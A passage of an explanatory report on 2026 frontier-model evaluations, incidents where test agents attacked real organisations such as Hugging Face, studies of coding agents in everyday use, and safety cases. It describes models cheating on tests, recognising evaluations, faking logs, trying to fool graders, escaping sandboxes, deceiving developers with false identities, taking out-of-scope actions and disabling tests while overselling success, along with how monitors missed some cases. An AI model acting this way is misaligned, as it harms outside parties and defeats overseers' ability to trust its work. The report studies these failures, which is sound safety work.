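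The estimate then depends on how METR scores the cheating. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, succeeding honestly three times, failing three times and cheating four times. Its success rate is 30% if METR counts cheating as failure, 70% if it counts cheating as success, and 50% if it discards those attempts. For Sol, the three methods gave very different results.

| How METR treats cheating | Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
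|---|---|---|
| As failure, the usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range where the tasks are reliable |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Scoring cheating as failure could understate Sol's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it without cheating, while scoring it as success credits Sol with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time human work. METR also says that the wording of the tasks and prompts may affect how often a model cheats.

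The choice of method changes how Sol compares with other models. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest figure would put it far ahead of both.

METR nevertheless agreed with OpenAI that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the company's Critical threshold for self-improvement. METR's own main test was inconclusive, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The same test had been more useful seven months earlier, when METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an upper limit of under six hours. This on-trend result supported its view that the model was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5.

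In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The reported cheating rates are lower bounds, as The Decoder explains, because the AI model that checked the records may have missed some cases. When asked afterwards, the models described their own behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of the cases, and often presented forbidden actions as permitted.

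### When the model recognises the test

METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly. OpenAI had avoided training against the model's chain of thought, had caught incidents through monitoring and had shared them with METR. METR reasoned that if the company could detect ordinary cheating and concealment, it would probably detect something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR said it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

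Astra came out ten weeks later. It misbehaved less than Sol in most of OpenAI's tests, and it also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. In the simulated coding work, Astra's reasoning suggested that it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original conversations, where various models had been doing real work.

To check whether this suspicion explained the improvement, OpenAI set aside the tasks in which either model had expressed it. Astra still drew about 57% fewer level-3 flags than Sol. This is useful evidence against the idea that Astra behaved well only because it detected that it was being watched. But the check excludes only tasks in which a model wrote down its suspicion, and Astra writes down less of its reasoning than Sol does.

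OpenAI also showed an AI judge pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time. It would pick a perfectly realistic simulation half the time, so Astra's simulations were close to realistic but still had some detectable differences.

Apollo Research found much more awareness of being tested in its own tests of deception and sabotage. At a high reasoning setting, Astra voiced a suspicion that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6%. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because of this awareness and the short testing period.

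OpenAI similarly proposes giving less weight to tests in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, treating them like tests whose questions the model has already seen in training. The problem appears to be growing. In its November 2026 card, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi infers that future Astra models will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. Two models are limited evidence for such a strong claim, although the direction is the same in both comparisons.

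Reading a model's reasoning can also reveal misbehaviour that doesn't show in its finished work. AISI gave models partly completed sabotage to see whether they would continue it. When Claude Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning disagreed with its outward account of what it had done in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for two earlier Claude models. A tester who saw only the finished work could have missed most of these disagreements, so this kind of test would be much weaker without readable reasoning.

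### Two tests that rank the models differently

OpenAI and AISI both tested whether Astra would attack computers outside the scope of a hacking exercise. Astra did much better than Sol in OpenAI's test and much worse than Sol in AISI's.

OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking exercises, and planted a second copy of each answer in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra did so in none.

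AISI simulated a difficult exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available by accident. Other AI models produced all the responses, so the tested model could not reach any real systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Such an attack puts malicious code into software that other people will install. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

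Skill may explain part of the difference, since completing an attack takes ability as well as willingness. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because Sol was capable enough to attack OpenAI's planted targets. A more likely reason is that the two tests offered different opportunities to attack. OpenAI's covered only two planted services. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its warnings about such results, noting that a rate of zero does not establish that Astra would stay within every limit in real use.

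The exact instructions mattered a good deal. In earlier results that AISI supplied for OpenAI's card, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% is well below the 29.2% that AISI published later, but the institute may have changed the test or its scoring in between. It is safer to compare Astra's 29.2% with Sol's 6.3%, since both come from the same set of results.

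Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results. Here, awareness could make a model look more dangerous than it is. If Astra attacked only when it correctly judged the targets to be fake, its attacks would be weak evidence of how it would treat real ones. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted outside their instructions.

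### A figure for the model, not the product

AISI ran its simulation with Astra's cyber classifiers switched off, so the 29.2% describes how the model behaved in one kind of difficult exercise. It doesn't estimate how often Astra will attack someone while working for an ordinary customer, who would rarely set such a task and would be using OpenAI's public product, which includes the classifiers.

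AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute disables some filters and allows internet access during testing to find out what a model can do, including for someone who wants to misuse it. If the classifiers were on and a tester saw no attacks, the tester could not tell whether the model had attempted none or the classifiers had blocked them.

If, for illustration, the classifiers stopped 99 of every 100 attacks, completed attacks in the same exercise would fall from 29.2% of runs to about 0.3%. A claim about the public product would need a measurement of the rate with classifiers. The rate without them still matters to anyone who worries that attackers will get past them. It also matters when developers test models themselves, which is when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations in 2026. AISI thinks that preventing harm may also require sandboxing and monitoring,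 but warns that both could become less reliable as models improve.

### Tests that stop too early

A claim that a model cannot do something depends on how long the testers let it run. In AISI's Zero Energy network, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If AISI had stopped every run after 40 hours, it would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168, so a 24-hour limit would have made the gap between the two models look much larger.

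AISI treats even these results as a minimum, because better software around the model, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could improve them. It has also found that raising the usual limits on computation changes how fast frontier models appear to improve. A developer who tests every model under the same fixed limit could therefore misjudge both the latest model's capabilities and the trend.

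The number of attempts matters for safeguards too. In OpenAI's automated tests of prompt injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. If each attack had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 15 tries would succeed about 3% of the time. When the security company Gray Swan used its own collection of attacks and allowed 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5%. That is much lower than Sol's 27.0%, but a customer who read only the 99.79% figure would expect a persistent attacker to succeed far less often.

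### Whether the results change decisions

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is evidence against the view that testing before release is mostly for show. It paused some of its own work because Astra might warrant a Critical rating, which it had not yet confirmed. In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished update, after internal tests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users. OpenAI was competing closely with Anthropic at the time, and it didn't release GPT-6.2 Astra until nearly two months later.

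Test results were probably not the only reason. OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny over its agents' attacks on outside systems, and had paused training of its most capable models. The explanation Bloomberg quoted includes no pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell how far GPT-6.1 missed the standard or whether GPT-6.2 met it.

As thezvi reports from the GPT-6.2 card, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 for two faults, one of which was similar to this. OpenAI also found that the new models were less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. It may well have judged the remaining problems correctly, but the public evidence does not show what result would have stopped the release.

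A developer can also make the right decision using an unreliable method. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with Anthropic's February 2026 decision to release that model, but thought its evaluation process was "breaking down" and was not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5. A cautious company can compensate for poor tests by assuming the worst, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. This becomes more burdensome as models improve, because there will be more and more dangers that the company can't rule out.

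### Who can check the evidence

Mistakes in an evaluation are easier to find when others can repeat it. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a public test of medical answers, 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the evaluation. Anyone with access to the model could have run that test and noticed a discrepancy, but nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the simulation on 54,218 internal tasks or inspect the conversations behind it.

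Checking is therefore hardest where the most is at stake, a pattern that Vishwarupe and colleagues call evidential inversion. They regard it as a failure of measurement and not just of transparency. Earlier research found that reported differences in models' attack success rates often come from how each team measured success. Without the prompts and scoring rules, a reader cannot tell whether one model is safer or was tested more leniently.

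They accept that developers should not publish some of this material, such as working methods for attacking software. Their proposal to the NeurIPS conference would have researchers list each safety claim in a paper and place the supporting evidence in one of three tiers. In the first, researchers publish everything needed to repeat the test. In the second, they show sensitive material to a confidential panel or approved auditors and publish a summary. The third is for evidence that researchers cannot show even in confidence. They could describe it, but could not use it to claim that a model falls below a danger threshold or is safe to release.

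Under these rules, OpenAI's browser attack would probably belong in the second tier, because publishing the details could help criminals and a few experts could confirm that it works. The proposal's main weakness is that it would bind only papers submitted to one conference, while developers publish system cards themselves. Vishwarupe and colleagues hope to influence official standards indirectly, since regulators draw on peer-reviewed research and EU law already requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them with standardised protocols.

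For now, outside checks depend on what the developer allows. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read its reasoning at full speed for two of them. It had no access to Sol's chain of thought, so it compared Astra's awareness with that of GPT-5.5 instead. METR had better access to Sol, including its raw chain of thought and a version without the usual safeguards. However, its confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI's legal and communications staff the right to approve its report. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions and that it could publish anything based on public information. But OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on private information, so METR warns against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

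More access to the finished model would help with some of these problems, such as short testing periods and missing comparisons. It would not settle METR's concern that training may teach models to hide misbehaviour instead of avoiding it. METR thinks a traditional evaluation before release cannot settle this concern, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

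## Investigations of the 2026 incidents and of everyday use

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved. OpenAI then gave METR some of the internal access METR had lacked when it evaluated Sol in June. That summer, Anthropic and the UK's AISI also found that models under test had acted against real organisations.

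### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, the agent is told about a flaw in a program and has to use it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers for the test and relied on sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and work in teams, and never meant to release. The rest ran on Sol. Many agents could not complete their exercise by the permitted route. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises. These were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved exercise was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as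 a solved one.

The agents could talk to each other because all their sandboxes drew software from one internal store, where they found a way to leave messages. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next, working for METR and Redwood Research. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise without using the flaw named in the exercise.

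Submitting those flags would have earned full marks. But the agents had read the academic paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a second grader would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the named flaw. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this second grader, which OpenAI had not set up. Some tried to replace the target program with an easier one, and others falsified the record of their own commands. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain faked entries, although all the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

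The search for clues about this grader led to the attack on Hugging Face. One agent found working login details that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and the next day it found a flaw in the company's systems. About 700 agents joined in. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

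Wijk and colleagues examined the reasons 100 agents gave in their chains of thought for joining during the busiest hour. Of the 100 agents, 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI says more simply that the agents were trying to steal answers. The difference affects the remedy, because keeping answers off the internet would remove the reason to steal them but not the reason to study the grader. However, an AI model sorted the reasons, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely.

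Both accounts fit the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3, since the agents acted on what they expected a grader to accept. But some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others. Several of them had already seen a flag obtained the wrong way and reasoned that they would fail anyway, so they thought they had little to lose. The research model's training in teamwork may also have contributed, but the investigators had no mandate to examine this.

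In their reasoning, the agents often recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it.

A few agents showed some restraint. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a hijacked account, and the agent that had proposed it complied. The investigators also searched for agents that had considered alerting a person to what was happening and found between three and six, none of which did so.

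### Nine weeks of warning signs

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before July. On 8 May, an agent in training needed files from the internet but had no access, so it tried to reach them by breaking through the software store. It failed, but within days other agents were leaving notes there. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and going online without permission.

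On 26 June, agents took administrator control of the store. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the store as a message board and a route through the network. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. Agents kept using the store until their traffic knocked it offline on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered the takeover, rebuilt the store and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Within about a day, agents had reached the internet by another route.

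The security tool worked in June, but the response failed. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, and it concedes that it could have acted sooner on some early signals.

In July, OpenAI's monitoring failed as well. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the breach three days later. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI first found evidence that its own agents were responsible on 20 July.

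The research model had also learned some of this behaviour in training. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind it and found that agents probed the infrastructure around them more as training went on. This sometimes earned a reward. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no setting for it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a positive reward. OpenAI had not intended to set impossible tasks, but says the scale of its training makes them hard to eliminate.

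The damage came from testing this model, which OpenAI never planned to release, so a safety judgement made at release would not have covered it.

### Limits on the outside investigation

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI let them read the agents' raw reasoning, made researchers available for questions and supplied more data when they found gaps. But OpenAI and the investigators had agreed the questions in advance, and these excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could also remove non-public material from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

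As a result, the evidence about the early warnings and the training comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The investigators did not see the company's report before publication and did not check its claims.

The investigators also had far more material than three people could read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they used agents running on Sol to search and summarise them, even though Sol had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

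These problems affect some findings more than others. To check whether their data was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had sent them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had gaps, so the records covered a little over 90% of that activity. The counts of agents and messages are therefore fairly reliable, but the accounts of motive depend more on Sol's reading.

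### Anthropic's change of mind

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests. It later found a fourth, from January 2026. One outside partner had built all the tests involved. The instructions told each model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left access open. They also did not say which systems the model was allowed to attack.

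Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept calling the internet a simulation, but it has since withdrawn that description. In a fuller assessment, Anthropic says it should not have made strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model said it believed. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

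The best evidence for this is an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that were checking new packages for threats. One of them leaked login details, which the model then used to enter a live database.

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original model's actions, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the original model had clearly made that judgment for only about 1% of its actions.

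Anthropic also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of reruns.

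The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so clearer instructions might have prevented much of the harm in this case. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realised that the internet was real, but that may have been luck, because it carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns.

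These experiments start partway through a transcript, so some of the bad behaviour may just be the model continuing what it was already doing. Anthropic also designed the tests and used AI models to grade the results. It has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently for at least eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### A test with the internet left on

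AISI's own hacking tests, run from 25 to 28 July, also led to actions against real people and organisations. As usual, the institute had disabled some safeguards and, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, had deliberately given the agents internet access. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by Sol. These counts alone do not show that Mythos 5 is more inclined to take such actions, because the comparison depends on how many of the runs each model had.

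In the worst case described in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026), agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created false identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), the attempts failed and, as far as the institute knows, caused no real-world harm.

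According to the legal news service Out-Law, AISI listed five factors that may have contributed, including that nobody had told the agents what they must not do online. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute had not anticipated behaviour this severe.

In all three organisations' tests, something failed at several levels.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic | AISI |
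|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed beforehand | Sandboxes would keep agents offline and apart | Models had no internet access | Agents could use the internet without acting this severely |
| What happened | About 700 agents joined an attack on a real company | Four incidents, in seven runs, reached real systems | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, without success |
| Model | Agents continued after noting that the attack was out of scope | Models explained away evidence or acted recklessly | Agents deceived real people |
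| Test set-up | Agents could not solve many exercises as intended | Instructions set no limits on targets | Instructions did not say what was forbidden online |
| Network | A shared software store gave a route to the internet | A configuration mistake left the internet open | AISI left the internet open by design |
| Monitoring | OpenAI missed the attack while it was under way | Anthropic found the incidents by searching old records | AISI noticed unusual data transfers on the last day |
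| Organisation | Staff let a test continue after an alert in June | Anthropic tightened its rules for testing partners only afterwards | AISI had not planned for this behaviour |

### Weak containment or a tendency in the models

On one reading, the organisations ran dangerous tests in poorly sealed environments. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. Irregular, quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, says that more capable models need more carefully controlled testing environments.

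OpenAI adds that its customers use models under different conditions. In preliminary experiments, it gave models the instructions and surrounding software from its coding product, Codex, and found that attempts to compromise systems outside an exercise could fall to less than 1% of their previous rate. It also found that the model it uses to review risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. Its classifiers would have blocked hacking requests like these before they reached the model.

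Such a large reduction from instructions and software is a strong argument for controls outside the model, but the remaining risk may still be too high when many agents run at once. A hundredfold reduction in the 700 attackers, for example, would leave seven, and a single agent found both the exposed login details and the first flaw in Hugging Face's systems. Containment can also fail again, as it did on 20 September, after OpenAI had begun to strengthen its research network. The company paused training of its most capable models for 11 days after that escape.

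The other reading is that the models tend to cross boundaries when a task is blocked, and that containment usually hides this. The agent that tried to break through OpenAI's software store on 8 May did no visible damage because its attempt failed. If every sandbox had held, outsiders would have seen no incidents, however often the models tried to escape. AISI's case is also hard to explain by poor containment, because the agents were allowed to use the internet and chose to deceive people there.

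But the tendency depends heavily on circumstances. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer it let them reason. In Anthropic's reruns, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the permitted targets was the last thing it had read. When it had taken three steps since the reminder, it stopped 40% of the time. Without a reminder, it never stopped. A good instruction at the start of a job could therefore lose much of its effect over a run of many hours.

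The evidence also counts against a more alarming version of this reading, in which the models pursued their own aims. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents often reasoned about deceiving automated graders and security checks but rarely about deceiving people, although they warn they may have missed stronger cases.

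The tendency therefore looks real but narrow. The models made the attempts, and weak containment let those attempts reach outsiders. Better sandboxes would have protected Hugging Face without changing what the agents tried to do. Better training might change that, and there is some evidence that it has. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But the newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true, so the result is weak evidence of how they would act on the real internet.

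A company also cannot assume that its layers of protection will fail independently. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. They caught the other incidents but missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The same bias would have caused errors in both the model and the monitor.

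### Coding sessions in ordinary use

Records of everyday work avoid two weaknesses of the incident evidence, because nobody has removed safeguards for a test and the model has no test to recognise. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which examines 8,600 real coding-agent sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, and from its own work.

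Transluce built judges with detailed criteria for overselling success, such as declaring unfinished work complete or concealing continuing errors, and for monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check on its work without the user's permission. Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%. Transluce reports that in such cases agents added code to a project's main version without authorisation, falsely claimed that reviewing agents had approved their work, or reasoned that they should not disable tests and then quietly did so.

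At those rates, a company that runs 1,000 sessions a week would see about 19 with severe monitor evasion. Evading a monitor is much less serious than breaking into another company, but as in the incidents, an agent got around a check instead of satisfying it. The figures depend on how the judges define "severe", and sessions that developers make public may not be typical.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead looked for moments when developers objected to what an agent had done, across 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. About 90% of the problems created extra work for developers or reduced their trust, without doing irreversible damage to a system. But where the record showed how a problem was resolved, the user had to correct the agent explicitly in 91% of cases.

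This method misses problems that developers never noticed, and successful overselling is hard to notice. A judge that reads the whole session can find some of those cases, but it may also flag actions the developer was happy with.

Tang and colleagues found that problems became less common overall, while broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them. Either kind could have become less frequent even as its share grew. For example, if problems fell from 10 to 6 per 100 sessions while the share involving broken constraints rose from 10% to 15%, those cases would fall from 1 per 100 sessions to 0.9. But a larger share of the remaining problems would be of the kind that matters most for oversight.

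### Why the incidents give no general rate

The studies of coding sessions include sessions in which nothing went wrong, whereas most investigations of the incidents started from known misconduct and worked backwards. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read came almost entirely from agents that had used the message board. How common the attack looks depends on which agents are counted. The 700 attackers were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in that period, but they included nearly all the agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began.

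AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 8% of all its runs, including the uneventful ones. The runs came from two difficult exercises with some safeguards turned off, so the figure is weak evidence of how often such actions occur when an ordinary customer makes a request.

Anthropic's searches were much larger. It first reviewed about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model might have reached the internet during a hacking test, and found six runs that attacked real systems, or about 1 in 23,500. It later scanned roughly 481 million transcripts from its tests, training and other internal work, and found no further incidents as severe. But when Anthropic simulated the conditions of Mythos 5's incident, the model took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time.

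These figures are compatible if very few of the transcripts combined an open route to the internet, mixed signals about whether it was real, and an exercise with no permitted solution. Anthropic says it had never tested a model under that combination before release. Turning the 80% into a forecast for customers would require measuring how often their work creates similar conditions, which none of these investigations did.

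## Safety cases that cover the system around the model

In the 2026 incidents, models took actions they should not have taken, and the networks, instructions and staff around them did not stop those actions in time. Testing the model alone could not have shown whether these protections would work. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries address such questions with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases in Britain's nuclear industry to 1965. AI developers have recently begun to write safety cases too.

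### A small case for a coding agent

A safety case has four parts. The claim is the conclusion that its authors want others to accept. The context sets out where the claim applies, including the system version, users, tasks and time period. The evidence may include test results, design records and experience in use. The argument explains why this evidence is enough to support the claim in this context.

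A list of test results contains only the evidence for a safety case. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model resisted 99.79% of automated prompt injections. A payments company cannot tell from that figure whether Astra would be safe as its coding agent, because that also depends on how many hidden instructions the agent will encounter and what it could do if it obeyed one.

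Suppose the company will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent puts malicious code into its live payment system over six months. The company claims that the chance is no higher than that for one version of the model working on three named projects. Its case might rest on five premises.

| Premise | Evidence | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely proposes malicious code, even when a file it reads contains an instruction to do so | The developer's tests and the company's own trial | The model |
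| The agent's credentials let it propose changes but not put them live | Account settings, checked by security staff | Permissions |
| The agent cannot reach the live system from its sandbox | Failed attempts by testers to break out | Isolation |
| Reviewers catch 19 in 20 malicious changes | A trial in which the company planted bad code | Supervision |
| Only trained engineers use the agent, and only on the three projects | Access records | Users |

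The argument connects these premises to the claim. Malicious code can reach the live system if a reviewer approves it by mistake or if the agent bypasses review. If the agent has a 1 in 100 chance of proposing a malicious change during the six months, and reviewers miss 1 in 20 such changes, the chance of a mistaken approval is 1 in 2,000. The permissions and the sandbox must then keep the chance of a bypass below another 1 in 2,000.

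Setting out the argument makes it easier to attack. The figure for reviewers comes from code that the company planted, but a model that writes a harmful change can also write a convincing explanation for it. The testers' failure to break out of the sandbox means little if the agent is a better hacker than they are. Both premises therefore depend partly on the model, although they seem to concern the company's own arrangements. Writers of safety cases call a reason to doubt a step in the argument a defeater, and a good case answers the ones its writers can find.

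The company can also draw the boundary of its safety case more widely or narrowly. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, point out that a model may be the whole system in one safety case and a component in another. They describe an Australian who asked an agent running on Claude whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking service did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by removing the first person on the list, which the user had not asked it to do, and could not restore the booking. A safety case about Claude alone would have covered the agent's decision but not the missing check in the booking service.

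### Safety over a system's whole life

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York compared the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed since 2024 with practice in established industries. They mainly object that the AI versions mostly defend a decision to release a finished model. The developer looks for dangerous behaviour, finds too little to block release, and argues that the model is safe to deploy.

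They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm. Engineers also test it against bird strikes, but the test is only one step in the argument. A comparable case for a model would start with the choice of training data and rewards, and would continue after release until the developer withdrew the model. It would have to address findings such as OpenAI's discovery, after the Hugging Face attack, that training had rewarded an agent for taking control of a machine. A case based only on tests of the finished model could omit such findings.

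Feakins and colleagues also found safety cases that present evidence for a claim without explaining why the evidence is enough. One template does this for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Readers cannot tell whether its authors have allowed for weak elicitation or for a model that recognised the test.

Another criticism is that some AI safety cases consider only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Safety engineers distinguish a hazard, a potential source of harm, from a risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause a catastrophe on that scale, and who decides. Engineers would record such a goal before then in a hazard log, which is a running list of dangers and who must deal with each. Even the harmless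 goblin habit would belong there, because a similar fault in a reward could spread a worse habit.

After identifying a hazard, engineers try to eliminate it. If they cannot, they reduce the risk, and a named risk owner decides whether to accept what remains. Feakins and colleagues apply this process to chemical and biological weapons. They think a developer cannot remove all the relevant knowledge from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse, adds further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and records the residual risk.

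British regulation requires the owner to make this risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. Under the British rule, a developer could not refuse such a safeguard merely because it was expensive.

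The rule works less well for the worst dangers. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would appear to be infinite. They suggest that the British rule eases this problem, but it seems more likely to make it worse. No finite cost is grossly disproportionate to preventing an infinite loss, so the owner would have to keep adding safeguards and could never release the model. Someone would have to set a maximum acceptable probability instead, and the engineering method does not provide one.

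Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods used elsewhere may work poorly for systems as unpredictable as frontier models. Their example, which covers weapons knowledge and models that only pretend to share their developers' goals, uses published research to illustrate what a fuller safety case could include. It does not show that writing one would have prevented any accident. They are more convincing when they reject an earlier paper's implication that evidence about an organisation's culture matters only for weaker systems. OpenAI's staff let a hacking test continue after an alert in June 2026, and the agents' skill made that mistake more serious.

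### When the customer gets only the model

A developer's safety case may not cover companies that build products on its model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), one of the papers that Feakins and colleagues criticise, expressly leaves out such companies.

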